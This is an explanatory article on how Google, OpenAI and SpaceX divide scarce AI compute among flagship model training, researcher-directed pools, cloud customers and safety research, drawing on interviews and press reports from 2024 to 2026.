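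Dai told Bloomberg that a large training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about a quarter, and that some people abandoned their work as a result. He said Google still keeps a pool of compute for individual researchers, but that it shrinks whenever the company is training a large model.

Supporters of central direction would say the system worked as it should. Under Brain's credit market, no one could have ordered twenty researchers to pause their work, and Google might never have had enough chips free at once. But a three-month pause can delay a project by much more than three months if its members move on to other work. Dai gave no figure for how many projects stopped, and he is now a startup founder who says he has better access to compute than he had at Google. Even so, his account is specific and fits what Google's leaders said publicly about concentrating resources.

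Google put less weight on the flagship in its statement on allocation. The company told Bloomberg that its process involves "balancing today's customer and user needs along with our long-term investments" in research and innovation. It did not say which gets priority when a Gemini run and a research project need the same chips. Pichai's remark about the foundation for everything else is a better guide because he named a priority.

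### Brin's push and the reorganisation of August 2026

Gemini 3 briefly overtook its competitors in November 2025, but by the following spring Google was behind again. Cai (2026) describes what followed in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, a Reuters report that draws on seven people with knowledge of Gemini's development. In April 2026, after Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told hundreds of employees at a meeting that DeepMind had to move faster. Two people familiar with his remarks said he had been urging key AI staff in recent months to go all in on Gemini.

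Brin holds no executive title, but one of Cai's sources said he used his implicit power as a co-founder to push resources towards particular areas, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human intervention. Anyone who expects this to work has another reason to put the flagship first, because the lab with the best model would then also improve its next one fastest.

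Google declined to answer Cai's questions about Brin's involvement. Hassabis had confirmed part of the story in February, when he told Fortune that Brin had been "in the weeds, programming". But the claim about resources rests on one anonymous source, who did not say how much compute moved. SemiAnalysis thinks Google lacks the conviction to build self-improving AI. Both accounts could be right if Brin was pushing a reluctant company.

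If Brin did redirect compute this way, he also bypassed the people formally responsible for it. A researcher deciding which project to join would have had to guess whether the official priorities or the co-founder's mattered more.

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis gave up day-to-day management of DeepMind and became its chair, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then its chief technology officer, took over. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis wrote that Kavukcuoglu now oversees Gemini's development, frontier research, and the teams behind the Gemini app and developer tools. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that he would have the final say on DeepMind's major decisions. One of Cai's sources said that Brin backed him, and another said that senior managers at Google Cloud expected him to ease their disputes with DeepMind over TPUs.

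The change made the future of research unrelated to Gemini uncertain. Dean left on the same day, as did Oriol Vinyals, another of Gemini's technical leaders. Three sources told Cai that staff under some of the departing leaders had been unusually free to do research that did not feed directly into Gemini. Google did not immediately say what would happen to their projects. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff at a meeting that day-to-day work would stay the same. A Google spokesperson told Nolan that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

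### When the leaders are wrong, or can't agree

When one person chooses the projects for all twenty of a lab's teams, a single mistake can set the lab back a year. Letting the teams choose for themselves reduces that risk, because the lab still has a few good results even if most of them choose badly.

Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on Gemini, believes he watched Google make such a mistake. He felt that the company was giving too little compute to post-training. He told Bloomberg that he and his colleague Misha Laskin were convinced reinforcement learning would be the next frontier, but it "wasn't clear" in 2024 that Google would go that way, and they left to found a company. Reinforcement learning has since become a large part of how labs train their models, so they were right about the method. But Antonoglou is telling the story after the fact, and people who argued for methods that failed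 rarely give interviews about it.

A DeepMind engineer told Nolan that Google made a later mistake in the summer of 2025, when it neglected coding because it was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Two of Cai's sources instead blamed the neglect on limited compute and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders, which left fewer resources for areas that turned out to be critical.

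These explanations have different remedies. If Google's leaders agreed on the wrong priority, concentrating compute made the error worse, and the lab would have done better to let more teams follow their own judgement. If the project leaders couldn't agree, Google had pooled its compute without giving anyone enough authority to direct it. Supporters of central direction can accept the second explanation and argue that Google needed a clearer chain of command.

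The August changes came close to that solution. Shazeer, Dean, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu had all been co-leads of Gemini. Shazeer left for OpenAI in June, and after 5 August only Kavukcuoglu remained.

Luan's description of a research leader's job also answers the first explanation. He compares the leader to a portfolio manager who persuades people to gather around a few good ideas, moves resources towards those that start to work and disbands the groups working on the others. He would also leave some room for bottom-up research. Such a leader doesn't have to guess right at the start, but does have to notice mistakes quickly and be able to act on them. The engineer who spoke to Nolan said that months had passed at Google before anyone realised the mistake about coding, and that catching up then became "political".

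But Kavukcuoglu was not new to the job. Five of Cai's sources said that he had taken over supervising model development more than a year before the reorganisation, so he held that role for much of the time in which Gemini fell behind. Hassabis also wrote in August that the models had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads "for a while". Perhaps he lacked the power to overrule his fellow leads, in which case having the final say could make a real difference. Or perhaps authority was never the main problem. SemiAnalysis blames a slow, bureaucratic and timid culture, and another engineer told Nolan that Google's usual answer to a failing project is a huge reorganisation and "a reallocation of compute and priorities".

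Two days after the announcement, SemiAnalysis put the odds of Google ever regaining the lead at zero. That forecast now looks much too confident. By early December Google had released at least three Gemini 4 models, including one for deep reasoning and one for quick everyday coding, and its models were again among the strongest available to the public. *从研究实验室到AI产品工厂，DeepMind正在改变谷歌* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Google had also released tools for speech, video editing and interactive virtual worlds within a few weeks. The push to go all in on Gemini had therefore not ended other work.

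Kavukcuoglu, who has the final say, can't take all the credit for this. Google said that it had begun training Gemini 4 before the reorganisation, and in September he was already describing the model as close to release, according to The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model*. Google had therefore made many of the decisions about Gemini 4's compute under the old arrangement, with its disagreements.

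## The case for letting researchers spend compute as they choose

Noam Shazeer has a higher opinion of Google Brain's credit market than Luan, who would have given him half of Google's TPUs. In February 2025, when Shazeer was a co-lead of Gemini, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Brain had been good at getting people to drop ideas that weren't working. He wanted Google to combine central direction with some of the freedom Brain's researchers had to spend compute as they chose.

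People who hold this view mostly accept that the flagship model needs a large block of chips, but they want the lab to reserve part of the rest for experiments that researchers choose themselves. Researchers would not need a manager's approval to use these chips, and leaders could not take them back when a big training run needed more.

### Why managers may choose badly

Nobody can reliably forecast which ideas will work or what they will be useful for. For example, distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, came out of work on image recognition. In Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier* (February 2026), Jeff Dean said that he, Geoffrey Hinton and Oriol Vinyals found in about 2014 that a group of about 50 models, each specialising in certain kinds of picture, did much better than a single general model. Running all 50 for every request was impractical, so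 they trained one model to reproduce the group's answers. Google now uses distillation to make its cheaper Flash models, and Dean said that each new Flash had matched or beaten the previous generation's larger Pro model. A committee ranking projects in 2014 by their value to chatbots would probably not have chosen this one. Dean did not say how the team got its chips, so his account is better evidence that research is hard to forecast than that researchers should be free to spend compute as they choose.

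Google also misjudged an invention that its own staff were using. Dean told Patel that employees chatted with an internal system called Meena during the pandemic, before ChatGPT came out. Google thought about chatbots as a search company would and worried about wrong and offensive answers. It did not see how useful people would find them for things they wouldn't ask a search engine.

Researchers can't forecast much better than managers, but they see their own failures first. Shazeer complained that top-down allocation gives researchers a reason to hide those failures. He said a leader hears from hundreds of groups, and every one reports that its work is going well and deserves more chips. If a manager has lent a researcher 50 chips for a project, admitting that the project has failed may mean losing them. A researcher who owns the right to the chips can drop the project and immediately use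 them for the next idea.

Shazeer's testimony carries weight because he was then one of the people who heard those requests, and he worked for the company whose system he was criticising. He also credited central direction of Gemini with increasing collaboration and making it rarer for five groups to build the same thing.

Having to get permission may also change what researchers propose. A safe project with an 80% chance of making training 1% more efficient has an average gain of 0.8%, while a long shot with a 5% chance of making it 40% more efficient has an average gain of 2%. But a researcher who needs a result to keep their chips will choose the safe project, because the long shot fails 19 times out of 20. The lab as a whole can take the risk, because if 100 researchers each try a different long shot and the outcomes are independent, the chance that all of them fail is below 1%.

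Managers could also fund long shots, so the case for letting researchers choose them depends on managers favoring projects with recent results. Frequent reviews make that more likely. OpenAI's leaders rank about 300 projects every month or two, so a project that needs a year to show results could lose its place at any of six or more reviews.

### How Google Brain's credit market worked

Four people who worked at Brain have described the market, and their accounts agree in outline. Andrew Dai and Anna Goldie, in the Bloomberg article that The Star carried, compared its changing prices to those of a stock market. Luan and Shazeer remember each person getting one credit, and Shazeer compared this allowance to a universal basic income. Researchers could pool their credits, and Goldie said some groups also used the credits of teammates who were asleep or on holiday.

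None of the four gave the exact rules, but a simple example shows how such a price rations chips. Suppose 40 researchers share 800 chips. Each researcher receives one credit a day and can save it for later. Each credit spent on a given day buys an equal share of that day's chips.

| Day | Credits spent | Chips per credit | Price of one chip for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day: all 40 researchers spend one credit | 40 | 20 | 0.05 credits |
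| Quiet Sunday: 20 researchers spend one credit | 20 | 40 | 0.025 credits |
| Before a conference deadline: all 40 spend two credits | 80 | 10 | 0.1 credits |

A researcher whose job can wait gets four times as many chips per credit on the quiet Sunday as before the deadline. People with urgent work spend more credits per chip, and nobody has to judge whose work is really urgent. The market also keeps chips busy, because when some researchers leave credits unspent, everyone else's credits buy more chips.

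Researchers who pool their chips can run larger experiments. Four colleagues can use 80 chips together on an ordinary day, and if two are on holiday, the other two can have 40 each. A researcher who wants more than that must persuade people outside the group to give up their own experiments. This is a demanding form of peer review, because the reviewers know the field and lose their own time if they approve a bad project, whereas a manager usually loses someone else's.

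The market fails when one run needs half the chips or more. A run on 400 of the 800 chips takes 20 credits a day when everybody is spending, so its leader has to persuade 19 colleagues to stop work, which is in line with what Luan told Latent Space. They would have to stop for the whole run, perhaps three months. Even then, the leader couldn't count on 400 chips. If the other 20 researchers spent two credits each before a deadline, the group's 20 credits would buy only 267 chips. The run would have to stop if it needed all 400 at once, whereas a small experiment can shrink or wait.

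The leader can't realistically repay the colleagues either. Nineteen people giving up a credit a day for 90 days contribute 1,710 credits, which one researcher would take nearly five years to earn. The leader can offer them a place on the paper, but most of the benefit of a successful model goes to the company, and each colleague would rather someone else gave up the credits. The price of a chip reflects what researchers would give up from their own equal allowances, not what GPT-3 would have been worth to Google.

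### Waste, and tests too large for a pool

Critics say free pools waste chips. Idle chips are easier to deal with, because a scheduler can lend them out and a market lowers their price. Poor and duplicated experiments are harder to prevent. Dean's memo about fragmented resources concerned chips that were in use, but on separate projects he thought should have been combined.

A few discoveries can make up for the compute that researchers spend as they choose. If a pool for this takes 5% of a lab's R&D compute, its discoveries have to make the other 95% about 5.3% more productive. One good training method could do that, and the lab would go on using it in later models. The pool also has to do better than the experiments leaders would otherwise have run with the same compute. Its supporters would answer that individuals will try things no committee member believes in, while committees tend to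 fund work like what they already fund. I know of no lab that has compared the two approaches.

The size of modern experiments is a more serious difficulty. Former Google employees told Bloomberg that until fairly recently, models were so small that a meaningful project needed little compute. A fixed amount of compute now covers much less of what researchers need. A final training run might use 60,000 chips for 120 days, which is within the range that Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4.5. A test with a hundredth of that compute would need 72,000 chip-days, so a researcher with 100 chips would take almost two years to finish it. Ten such researchers who pooled their chips could finish in 72 days, but a test with a tenth of the final run's compute would take them almost two years.

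A pool of chips that researchers can use as they choose is often enough for the first trial of an idea, but rarely for the trial that settles whether it works in a large model. Someone with authority over more chips has to choose which ideas go further. The pool still helps with that choice, because that person can look at a result instead of relying on a researcher's promise. Shazeer himself proposed assigning some chips from the top and some from the bottom, to encourage both collaboration and flexibility.

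Leaders can also influence what people do with discretionary chips without giving orders. Dean told Patel that he kept an internal slide deck of "wacky ideas" and hoped colleagues would get excited about one and want to work on it with him.

### What replaced the market

According to Dai, the pool that Google still keeps for individual researchers shrinks during large training runs, so it lacks the protection that supporters of free pools want. A project that needs chips steadily for a year could stall halfway, as some did during the 2024 pause.

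Dai told Bloomberg that to get more compute, researchers now often choose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next Gemini, because leaders find those easier to justify. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023 and is now chief scientist of the startup Goodfire, said that some researchers at top labs work on language models even though their real interests lie elsewhere. He said they expect compute and promotion if they join the big training run and no chips if they don't. According to Bloomberg's sources, access to compute also affects which leaders people at DeepMind align themselves with.

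Some people escaped this pressure, including the staff whom Cai described as unusually free to work on things other than Gemini. Particular managers apparently gave them that freedom, and those managers left in August 2026. A rule giving every researcher a fixed amount of compute would have lasted longer.

Google partly intends to draw research towards Gemini, because research that improves its flagship model reaches a great many users. The drawback is that researchers never propose some other projects, and neither Google nor its critics can count those.

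### Andrew Dai's board game

In the summer of 2025, while still at Google's AI lab, Dai photographed a board game he was playing and asked Gemini who was winning. Neither Gemini nor rival models could tell him. He became convinced that someone needed to build AI that better understood what was happening in an image.

He discussed the idea with colleagues and soon concluded that he could not get enough compute for it inside Google. He left and founded Elorian, which works on visual reasoning and which he hopes will serve architecture, cars and robotics, among other industries. In August 2026 he was still arguing that frontier models struggled with complex visual reasoning and that simply scaling up systems built around language might not fix this (Lorica, 2026, *Reasoning Doesn't Start With Language*).

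He doesn't mention a manager turning him down. If he never asked, Google's leaders never had the chance to weigh the idea, which is the harm supporters of a free pool expect from a permission system. But then we also don't know what the leaders would have said.

A Brain-style allowance might not have kept Dai either. One researcher's chips would have been enough to document the failure and try some small remedies, but training a competitive model for images takes far more. Dean described a way to use less compute in specialised fields by starting from a strong general model and training it further on data from the field, as he would for robotics. Dai's doubts about language-centred models suggest that this would not have satisfied him.

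### Founding a company to get compute

Founders still have to persuade somebody to pay for their chips, but they can then decide how to use them. Dai said a startup that pays for a year of compute knows it will get it: "No one's going to take it away from you." Goldie, who turned down Google's offer of more compute and left to found Ricursive Intelligence, said she no longer had to ask "like 10 layers above me for permission". Both were talking about control rather than the amount of compute, and Elorian doesn't seem to have chips to spare, since Dai also said he looks for researchers who are used to limited resources.

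Discovery Loop is the most prominent case. Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Vinyals and Quoc Le left Google in August 2026 to found it. They aim to automate research with software that proposes experiments, runs them, evaluates the results and tries again. By December it had raised $1.2 billion and had 43 people, according to Dean's *Our Seed Round* (2026). Within days of the launch, the team built its own cluster scheduler, file system and tools for managing code, and Dean writes that it now has "complete control" over when and where its experiments run. He claims that his staff are at least ten times as productive as people he has seen elsewhere, but he doesn't say how he measured this.

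The money gives Discovery Loop control over a fairly modest amount of compute. If it spent half of the money on H100s at $2 an hour, it could rent about 17,000 of them for two years. That is a lot for 43 people, but it is 1% of the capacity that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI at the end of 2025.

It is also not fully independent, because Google is a founding investor and will supply its computing power for at least the first year, GeekWire reported. Ineffable Intelligence, the London startup of David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, has a similar relationship with Google. It raised $1.1 billion in its seed round and chose Google's cloud as its preferred supplier, according to a joint announcement by the startup and Google Cloud (2026). The deal gives it Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs to train what it calls "superlearners" by reinforcement learning (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable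 Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*). Thinking Machines Lab, the startup of former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, also rents from Google, according to eWeek's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab Lands Billion-Dollar Google Cloud Deal* (2026).

SemiAnalysis sees a pattern that Silver set and Dean followed, in which researchers leave Google, raise billions, partly from Google's venture arm, and spend the money on GPUs in Google's cloud. Rationing a researcher's chips and then renting chips to the same person can make sense for Google because outside investors now bear most of the risk that the idea fails. Google collects rent and, if it has invested, a share of any success.

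A founder can also raise enough venture capital at once to outbid hundreds of other users, in exchange for shares in the company. Under Brain's credit system, Shazeer had no comparable way to buy out 19 colleagues.

None of this proves that a shortage of compute drives people out. In his launch thread, which Jacobs and Dean published on the site of one of his investors, Dean gives automating experiments as the reason for the company and doesn't complain about chips at Google. As a co-lead of Gemini, he probably wasn't short of them. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Fortune (2026) that people had recently left because of large cash offers from rivals, frustration at Google's position in the race, low morale, and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. They were explaining departures in general, many of them to other big labs, so founders may have different reasons.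 But CNBC found Google researchers who were frustrated at not getting chips for ambitious projects, according to The Next Web's *Google Cloud is booming by selling the AI chips*.

Founders have good reasons to present their story as being about freedom and compute. It suggests to investors that Google has neglected a valuable idea, and it attracts researchers who are tired of waiting for compute. Dean's funding announcement is also a recruitment notice. Founders who speak to reporters have also usually just raised money, and those who ran out of compute are harder to find.

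A successful founder's freedom doesn't automatically extend to the staff. Goldie said she listens to her employees' ideas and decides with her co-founder. That chain is much shorter than Google's, but the people in charge still decide. Few researchers can raise $1 billion on their reputation, whereas Brain gave its newest researcher the same credit it gave Shazeer.

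## The case for putting products and customers first

Some of the researchers who left Google to get more compute now rent it from Google Cloud. They still compete with their former colleagues for Google's capacity, but may have a better chance of getting it as paying customers. People who would put customers first think labs should give them this advantage, because customers' money buys the next chips.

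OpenAI makes this argument in an infographic titled "OpenAI's Compute Flywheel". According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*, the infographic shows more compute leading to better products, and those leading to more revenue, which can pay for more compute. Suppose a lab rents GPUs at $2 an hour, and customers pay $4 for what each GPU produces in an hour. If the lab moves 1,000 GPUs from research to customers for three months, it takes in about $8.8 million, enough to rent 1,000 GPUs for the researchers for six months, twice as long as they went without.

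That works only if the lab spends the money on research and can find chips to rent. In October 2026 Sundar Pichai said that a new customer would find it "incredibly difficult" to secure capacity for 2027, EconoTimes reported. A team that gives up its GPUs this winter might have to wait until 2028 for replacements.

Contracts are a second reason to serve customers first. In July 2026 Google Cloud had a backlog of $514 billion in contracted work that it had not yet recorded as revenue, or about five years of sales at the second-quarter rate. A cloud company that fails to deliver may owe compensation and will find the next contract harder to win, while a research team has no contract to enforce if its experiment is delayed by three months.

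Serving customers is also more urgent than running experiments. If a chatbot stops answering, its users may switch to a competitor's within the hour, but an experiment will usually give the same result a week later. A lab cannot install more chips in time to meet a sudden rise in demand. Pichai said that Google's supply in 2026 reflected choices he had made in 2024. The extra chips must therefore come from elsewhere in the company, and research is often the only large use that can stop at short notice.

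### Why research is easy to postpone

Defenders of research reply that research created the product. Google's Gemini 4 Argon used 25 trillion tokens in its first 72 hours, three times as many as Gemini 3.0 did, according to 龙's *谷歌CEO最新访谈*. That is about 5.8 billion tokens a minute, or roughly 25% of the traffic SemiAnalysis reported for all outside developers' use of Gemini in the second quarter. Without the research behind the model, Google would have had far less demand to serve.

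Managers see an outage immediately and hear complaints from customers, but they may never learn what a postponed experiment would have found. This makes it easy to take compute from research too often, even if each decision is sensible. A lab that diverts a third of its research compute for six weeks loses the equivalent of two weeks' research. If it does this four times in a year, it loses eight weeks, or about 15% of the year. The true loss is probably larger, because some people never return to a paused project, as Andrew Dai said happened at Google in 2024.

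The two sides disagree mainly about how often emergencies happen and whether research gets its chips back afterwards. A lab that borrows chips from research for two weeks and then returns them has used its compute well. But a popular product may keep needing those chips, in which case research loses them permanently without anyone having decided that it should.

### OpenAI's image launch of March 2025

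OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, and people used it to make enormous numbers of pictures, many in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli. OpenAI had not set aside enough GPUs for the launch. TBPN Digest's *OpenAI's Will Depue on the Ghibli explosion* (2025) summarises a 1 April interview with Will Depue, who worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI, and presents the shortage as a sign that even OpenAI's forecasters had underestimated demand.

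Greg Brockman said in a video OpenAI posted at the end of the year that the company had made "very painful decisions to take a bunch of compute from research" and use it to serve the new demand. He called this "sacrificing the future for the present".

The diversion very probably took place, though its size is less certain. Gizmodo read the video partly as a justification for OpenAI's spending on data centres and partly as an excuse for falling behind Google, whose Gemini 3 had just come out. Brockman did have a reason to stress the shortage. But a company that is trying to hire researchers doesn't gain much by telling them that it moved GPUs from research to image generation, and Depue had described the shortage during the week it happened.

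OpenAI spent about a quarter of its compute budget on inference in 2024. If the share was similar in March 2025, doubling inference would have taken about a third of the compute left for R&D. The actual diversion may have been much smaller, because image generation was only one use of ChatGPT. Nobody seems to have said publicly which projects lost their GPUs, for how long, or whether any of them missed a deadline, so outsiders can't tell whether the launch delayed a model by a month or only frustrated some people for a week.

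A lab in this position can instead make users wait or limit how many images each can create, and accept that some will leave. It can also keep spare GPUs ready for launches, but that also takes GPUs from research unless the lab lends them to researchers between launches, as shared clusters do with idle quotas.

Products can also lose the competition for GPUs. By April 2026, OpenAI had shut down its video generation, as the interviewer noted in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*.

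### Cloud, Search and DeepMind

Google's teams constantly compete for TPUs. Google Cloud wants them for its customers, Search for its users, and DeepMind for research. "Inside Google, every TPU has three suitors", the AI researcher Oren Etzioni told Bloomberg in May 2026, in the article that The Star carried. Current and former employees said researchers sometimes felt they were losing compute to paying customers. Etzioni, a professor emeritus at the University of Washington, thought anyone with a speculative project was in a tough position against a customer who brought in revenue.

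In August, SemiAnalysis wrote that Gemini and Google Cloud used to "desperately fight for compute allocation" and that Thomas Kurian, Google Cloud's chief executive, had won. Its best evidence was its estimate that direct sales to Anthropic, one of Gemini's main competitors, will account for more than 20% of the TPUs Google ships between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027. Anthropic also rents hundreds of thousands of TPUs from Google Cloud. When an interviewer asked Kurian why he sold compute to a rival, he said it followed from Google being a "platform company".

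This is hard to reconcile with Pichai's statement that DeepMind has first claim on compute, a policy he described as "forgoing short-term revenues". He was speaking to Alex Kantrowitz in a *Big Technology Podcast* interview published on October 20. In 龙's fuller account of the interview, Pichai treats having enough compute to stay at the frontier as non-negotiable and says that Google Cloud is always giving up revenue for it.

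Before he answered SemiAnalysis, he had already told investors on a July earnings call that the first priority in allocating TPUs was "what we need to compete at the frontier" (Haranas, 2026, *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise*). Many of those investors would have liked to hear that Google was selling every chip it could.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Pichai was talking mostly about frontier models, while the employees who complained in May included people who wanted to work on something other than Gemini. Their projects could have low priority even if Gemini has the highest. The more compute Google reserves for training Gemini and fulfilling customer contracts, the less it has left for everyone else at DeepMind.

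SemiAnalysis was writing about chips that Google had not yet made. Google plans its capacity two to three years ahead, so DeepMind can have first claim on the TPUs running today while Google sells a large part of those it will make next year. First claim also doesn't guarantee DeepMind a particular share, because Google could sign the sales contracts first and then let DeepMind choose from what remains.

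Pichai's remarks in July partly answer this. He said that when customers want TPUs as bare infrastructure, Google increasingly looks for ways to put them in the customers' own data centres or in other companies', as in a project with the investment firm Blackstone. If Google is short of buildings and electricity, TPUs that run elsewhere take little computing power away from DeepMind. But if the factories can't make enough TPUs, each TPU sold is one that DeepMind could have had. Pichai did not say which shortage was worse.

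In April 2026 Pichai said that half of Google's capital spending was going to Google Cloud, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian About the Agentic Moment*. That figure doesn't settle much in the cloud business's favour, because Pichai told investors in July that, even for most cloud customers, Google uses its chips mainly to serve its own models. Someone who pays Google Cloud for Gemini is also DeepMind's customer, and that money makes a better Gemini easier to justify, unlike money from a customer who rents TPUs to train a rival model.

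The best evidence would be the number of TPU-hours that Google spends each quarter on training Gemini, on other research, on serving its own products and on outside customers. If the hours for other research fell while customers' use grew, the researchers' complaint would be right, whatever happened to Gemini. Google has this information, and Pichai reportedly spends an hour every week on TPU allocation and knows how much each project and team uses. But in October, as EconoTimes pointed out, he gave no figures for the compute assigned to research, the revenue forgone or the number of cloud customers affected.

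Dai's example from 2024 shows a Gemini run displacing other research. No one has described a case in which Google delayed delivery to a cloud customer so that a DeepMind experiment could go ahead. One or two such cases would make Pichai's account much more convincing. For now, his account seems right for the flagship model, because he has been consistent about it and Gemini 4 has arrived. The researchers' account seems right for most other work. SemiAnalysis has shown that Google Cloud sells a great deal of compute, but not that DeepMind requested that compute and was turned down.

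Pichai also told Kantrowitz that some constraint is good for AI researchers because it makes them creative and pushes them towards more efficient algorithms. This is probably partly true, but the belief is also convenient for Pichai, who does the rationing. And constraint doesn't help a researcher whose method is already efficient and needs a test on a large model.

Google has eased the conflict partly by renting chips from others. Pichai said that it had leased short-term capacity over the preceding year to help some customers. It also pays SpaceX $920 million a month for compute, according to a SpaceX filing with the US securities regulator cited in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026). If Google uses this capacity for customers, it is paying to avoid taking chips from its own teams.

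### SpaceX and the price of an experiment

SpaceX develops the Grok models and also rents GPUs to companies with competing models. It first rented out chips that its own researchers had struggled to use. Engineers had trouble linking Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, to the company's other sites because of network delays and mismatched chips. SpaceX then leased it to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to Constantin (2026) in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The lease probably did fairly little harm to Grok's development.

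The business soon grew well beyond unwanted chips. Elon Musk was reluctant at first but came to embrace it, and over the summer SpaceX discussed a lease with Microsoft, according to The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*. By November Anthropic was paying about $3.1 billion a month, according to Kitson's *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate* (2026), which cites The New York Times. The agreements are worth up to $120.5 billion in total, according to Anthropic filings cited in IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). Rent from Anthropic and Google now makes up more than half of SpaceX's income.

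That last figure comes from *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'* (Udinmwen, 2026), which also reports that Musk had warned engineers that "wasting GPUs" was a firing offence. Kitson adds that Musk pressed technical staff to focus more on revenue per GPU than on technical benchmarks. Musk also briefly renamed an internal chat group, perhaps as a joke, after the idea of selling compute because SpaceX's own products weren't competitive enough.

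The opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best alternative it rules out. Suppose a SpaceX researcher wants 1,000 GPUs for a week. SpaceX has already bought them, so if they would otherwise sit idle, the experiment costs little more than electricity. *the warring states period frontier labs edition*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives 300 megawatts for the 220,000 GPUs in Anthropic's first lease, or about 1.4 kilowatts each. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the week's electricity would cost about $18,000. If a tenant wants the same GPUs, the experiment also costs SpaceX the rent it would have collected.

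| Tenant | Rent per month | GPUs | Rent per GPU-hour | Rent for 1,000 GPUs for a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (first lease) | $1.25 billion | 220,000 | $7.80 | $1.3 million |
| Google | $920 million | 110,000 | $11.50 | $1.9 million |

The same research experiment now costs at least 70 times as much. Both rents are far above the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Epoch AI assumed for the cluster behind GPT-4.5. Newer chips and the shortage presumably each explain part of the difference.

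Even when the opportunity cost is high, SpaceX should approve the request if the experiment's expected benefit is higher. If the experiment has one chance in twenty of working, success must be worth at least $26 million to justify $1.3 million in lost rent. A method that cut 5% from a training bill of $1 billion a year would save $50 million, so the experiment would be worth running. A 1% cut would save only $10 million, which would not justify the lost rent, though the experiment would have been an easy choice when the GPUs were idle.

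In practice the comparison is less even, because the tenant's offer is set in a contract and the experiment's value is a guess. Judging by revenue per GPU makes the problem worse. An experiment earns nothing this quarter, so by that measure even the experiment worth $50 million loses to any rental. A better measure would count what research adds to later models, but no lab knows how to calculate that reliably.

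The rental price also overstates what SpaceX gives up to run a small experiment. Anthropic and Google lease GPUs by the hundred thousand for months at a time, and neither is looking to rent eight for an afternoon. Once SpaceX has decided how many GPUs to keep, a small job mostly displaces another internal job, and SpaceX gives up whatever that job would have produced. The rental price matters most when SpaceX is deciding how many GPUs to keep.

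It also matters what Musk means by waste. Idle GPUs and badly written code are clearly wasteful, but a failed experiment may not be. Engineers who fear for their jobs may not rely on that distinction, and could avoid risky ideas or keep their GPUs busy with work of little value, like the users at the search company who added infinite loops to their code.

SpaceX's cuts and results suggest that the pressure has fallen mainly on teams outside its flagship, Grok. The company has sidelined Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, and moved staff from a project called Digital Optimus to Grok's core functions. Grok improved during the same period. In August 2026, with the rental business under way, Grok 4.6 scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max on a widely followed index of model performance, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). A lab can evidently rent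 out many GPUs and still build a strong model. It is harder to tell whether Grok would have been better with the GPUs that Anthropic was using.

### Leases that research can recall

A lab that rents out its chips can keep the right to take them back. SemiAnalysis says that Meta and SpaceX rent out spare capacity at attractive rates while keeping the option to "claw everything back for your research team". By contrast, it says, Google has sold compute to Gemini's competitors on long contracts with no hope of returning it to DeepMind.

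A tenant will normally pay less for chips it might lose. Suppose a long contract pays $8 per GPU-hour and a lease that the lab can recall pays $7. The lab expects its own research to be worth less than $7, but a discovery might raise that to $12. If the chance of a discovery is one in five, the recallable lease is worth $8 on average (four-fifths of $7 plus one-fifth of $12), the same as the long contract. If the lab thinks a discovery is more likely than that, it should choose the recallable lease.

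A lab that rents out its GPUs on a long contract can borrow against the guaranteed rent to build more data centres, and some of the new chips may go to research. SpaceX plans to spend $74 billion on sites in Texas and Arizona, according to Kitson. A long contract also protects the lab if GPU prices fall, which makes it attractive to a company that doubts it will need the chips.

The right to recall chips is less useful to researchers if they have to wait. On a shared cluster, a team usually gets its GPUs back within minutes. A tenant that serves millions of users can't give them up that fast, so a lease needs a notice period. Three months' notice would have been useless to OpenAI in the week of its image launch, though it could help a lab planning a large training run for the following year. Managers also have to be willing to recall the chips. Recalling 100,000 GPUs at the rent Google pays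 would mean giving up more than $800 million a month, and the research team would have to justify that loss every month until it produced results.

When the owner of rented chips keeps this right, the risk passes to the renter's researchers, who may lose their experiments because another company's researchers need the chips. Anthropic rents nearly all its hardware, so its teams are more exposed to this risk than Google's.

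Tenants, too, may be able to end their agreements. From 2027 Google can leave its agreement with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, though Musk says Google wants more compute, according to Kowalski. If Google left, SpaceX would lose $920 million a month and get 110,000 GPUs back. SpaceX's researchers could then ask for those GPUs, but so could another tenant.

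## The case for a guaranteed share for safety research

A lab can rent its GPUs to cloud customers or use them to train a better flagship model to sell. Safety research, such as studying how a model deceives its testers or trying out ways for people to supervise models more capable than themselves, usually offers no comparable return within the year. Supporters of a guaranteed share expect safety research to lose nearly every allocation decision that managers base on near-term value, so they want the lab to fix safety's share in advance.

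Suppose a safety project needs a year of work, and its results are needed for a model due in two years. Managers set budgets every quarter, and each quarter some other project would help the next release. They can turn the safety project down four times in a row and it could still finish on time, so each of those refusals looks harmless, but a fifth would make it late. In practice nobody knows exactly how long the project will take, so managers can't tell which refusal will make it late.

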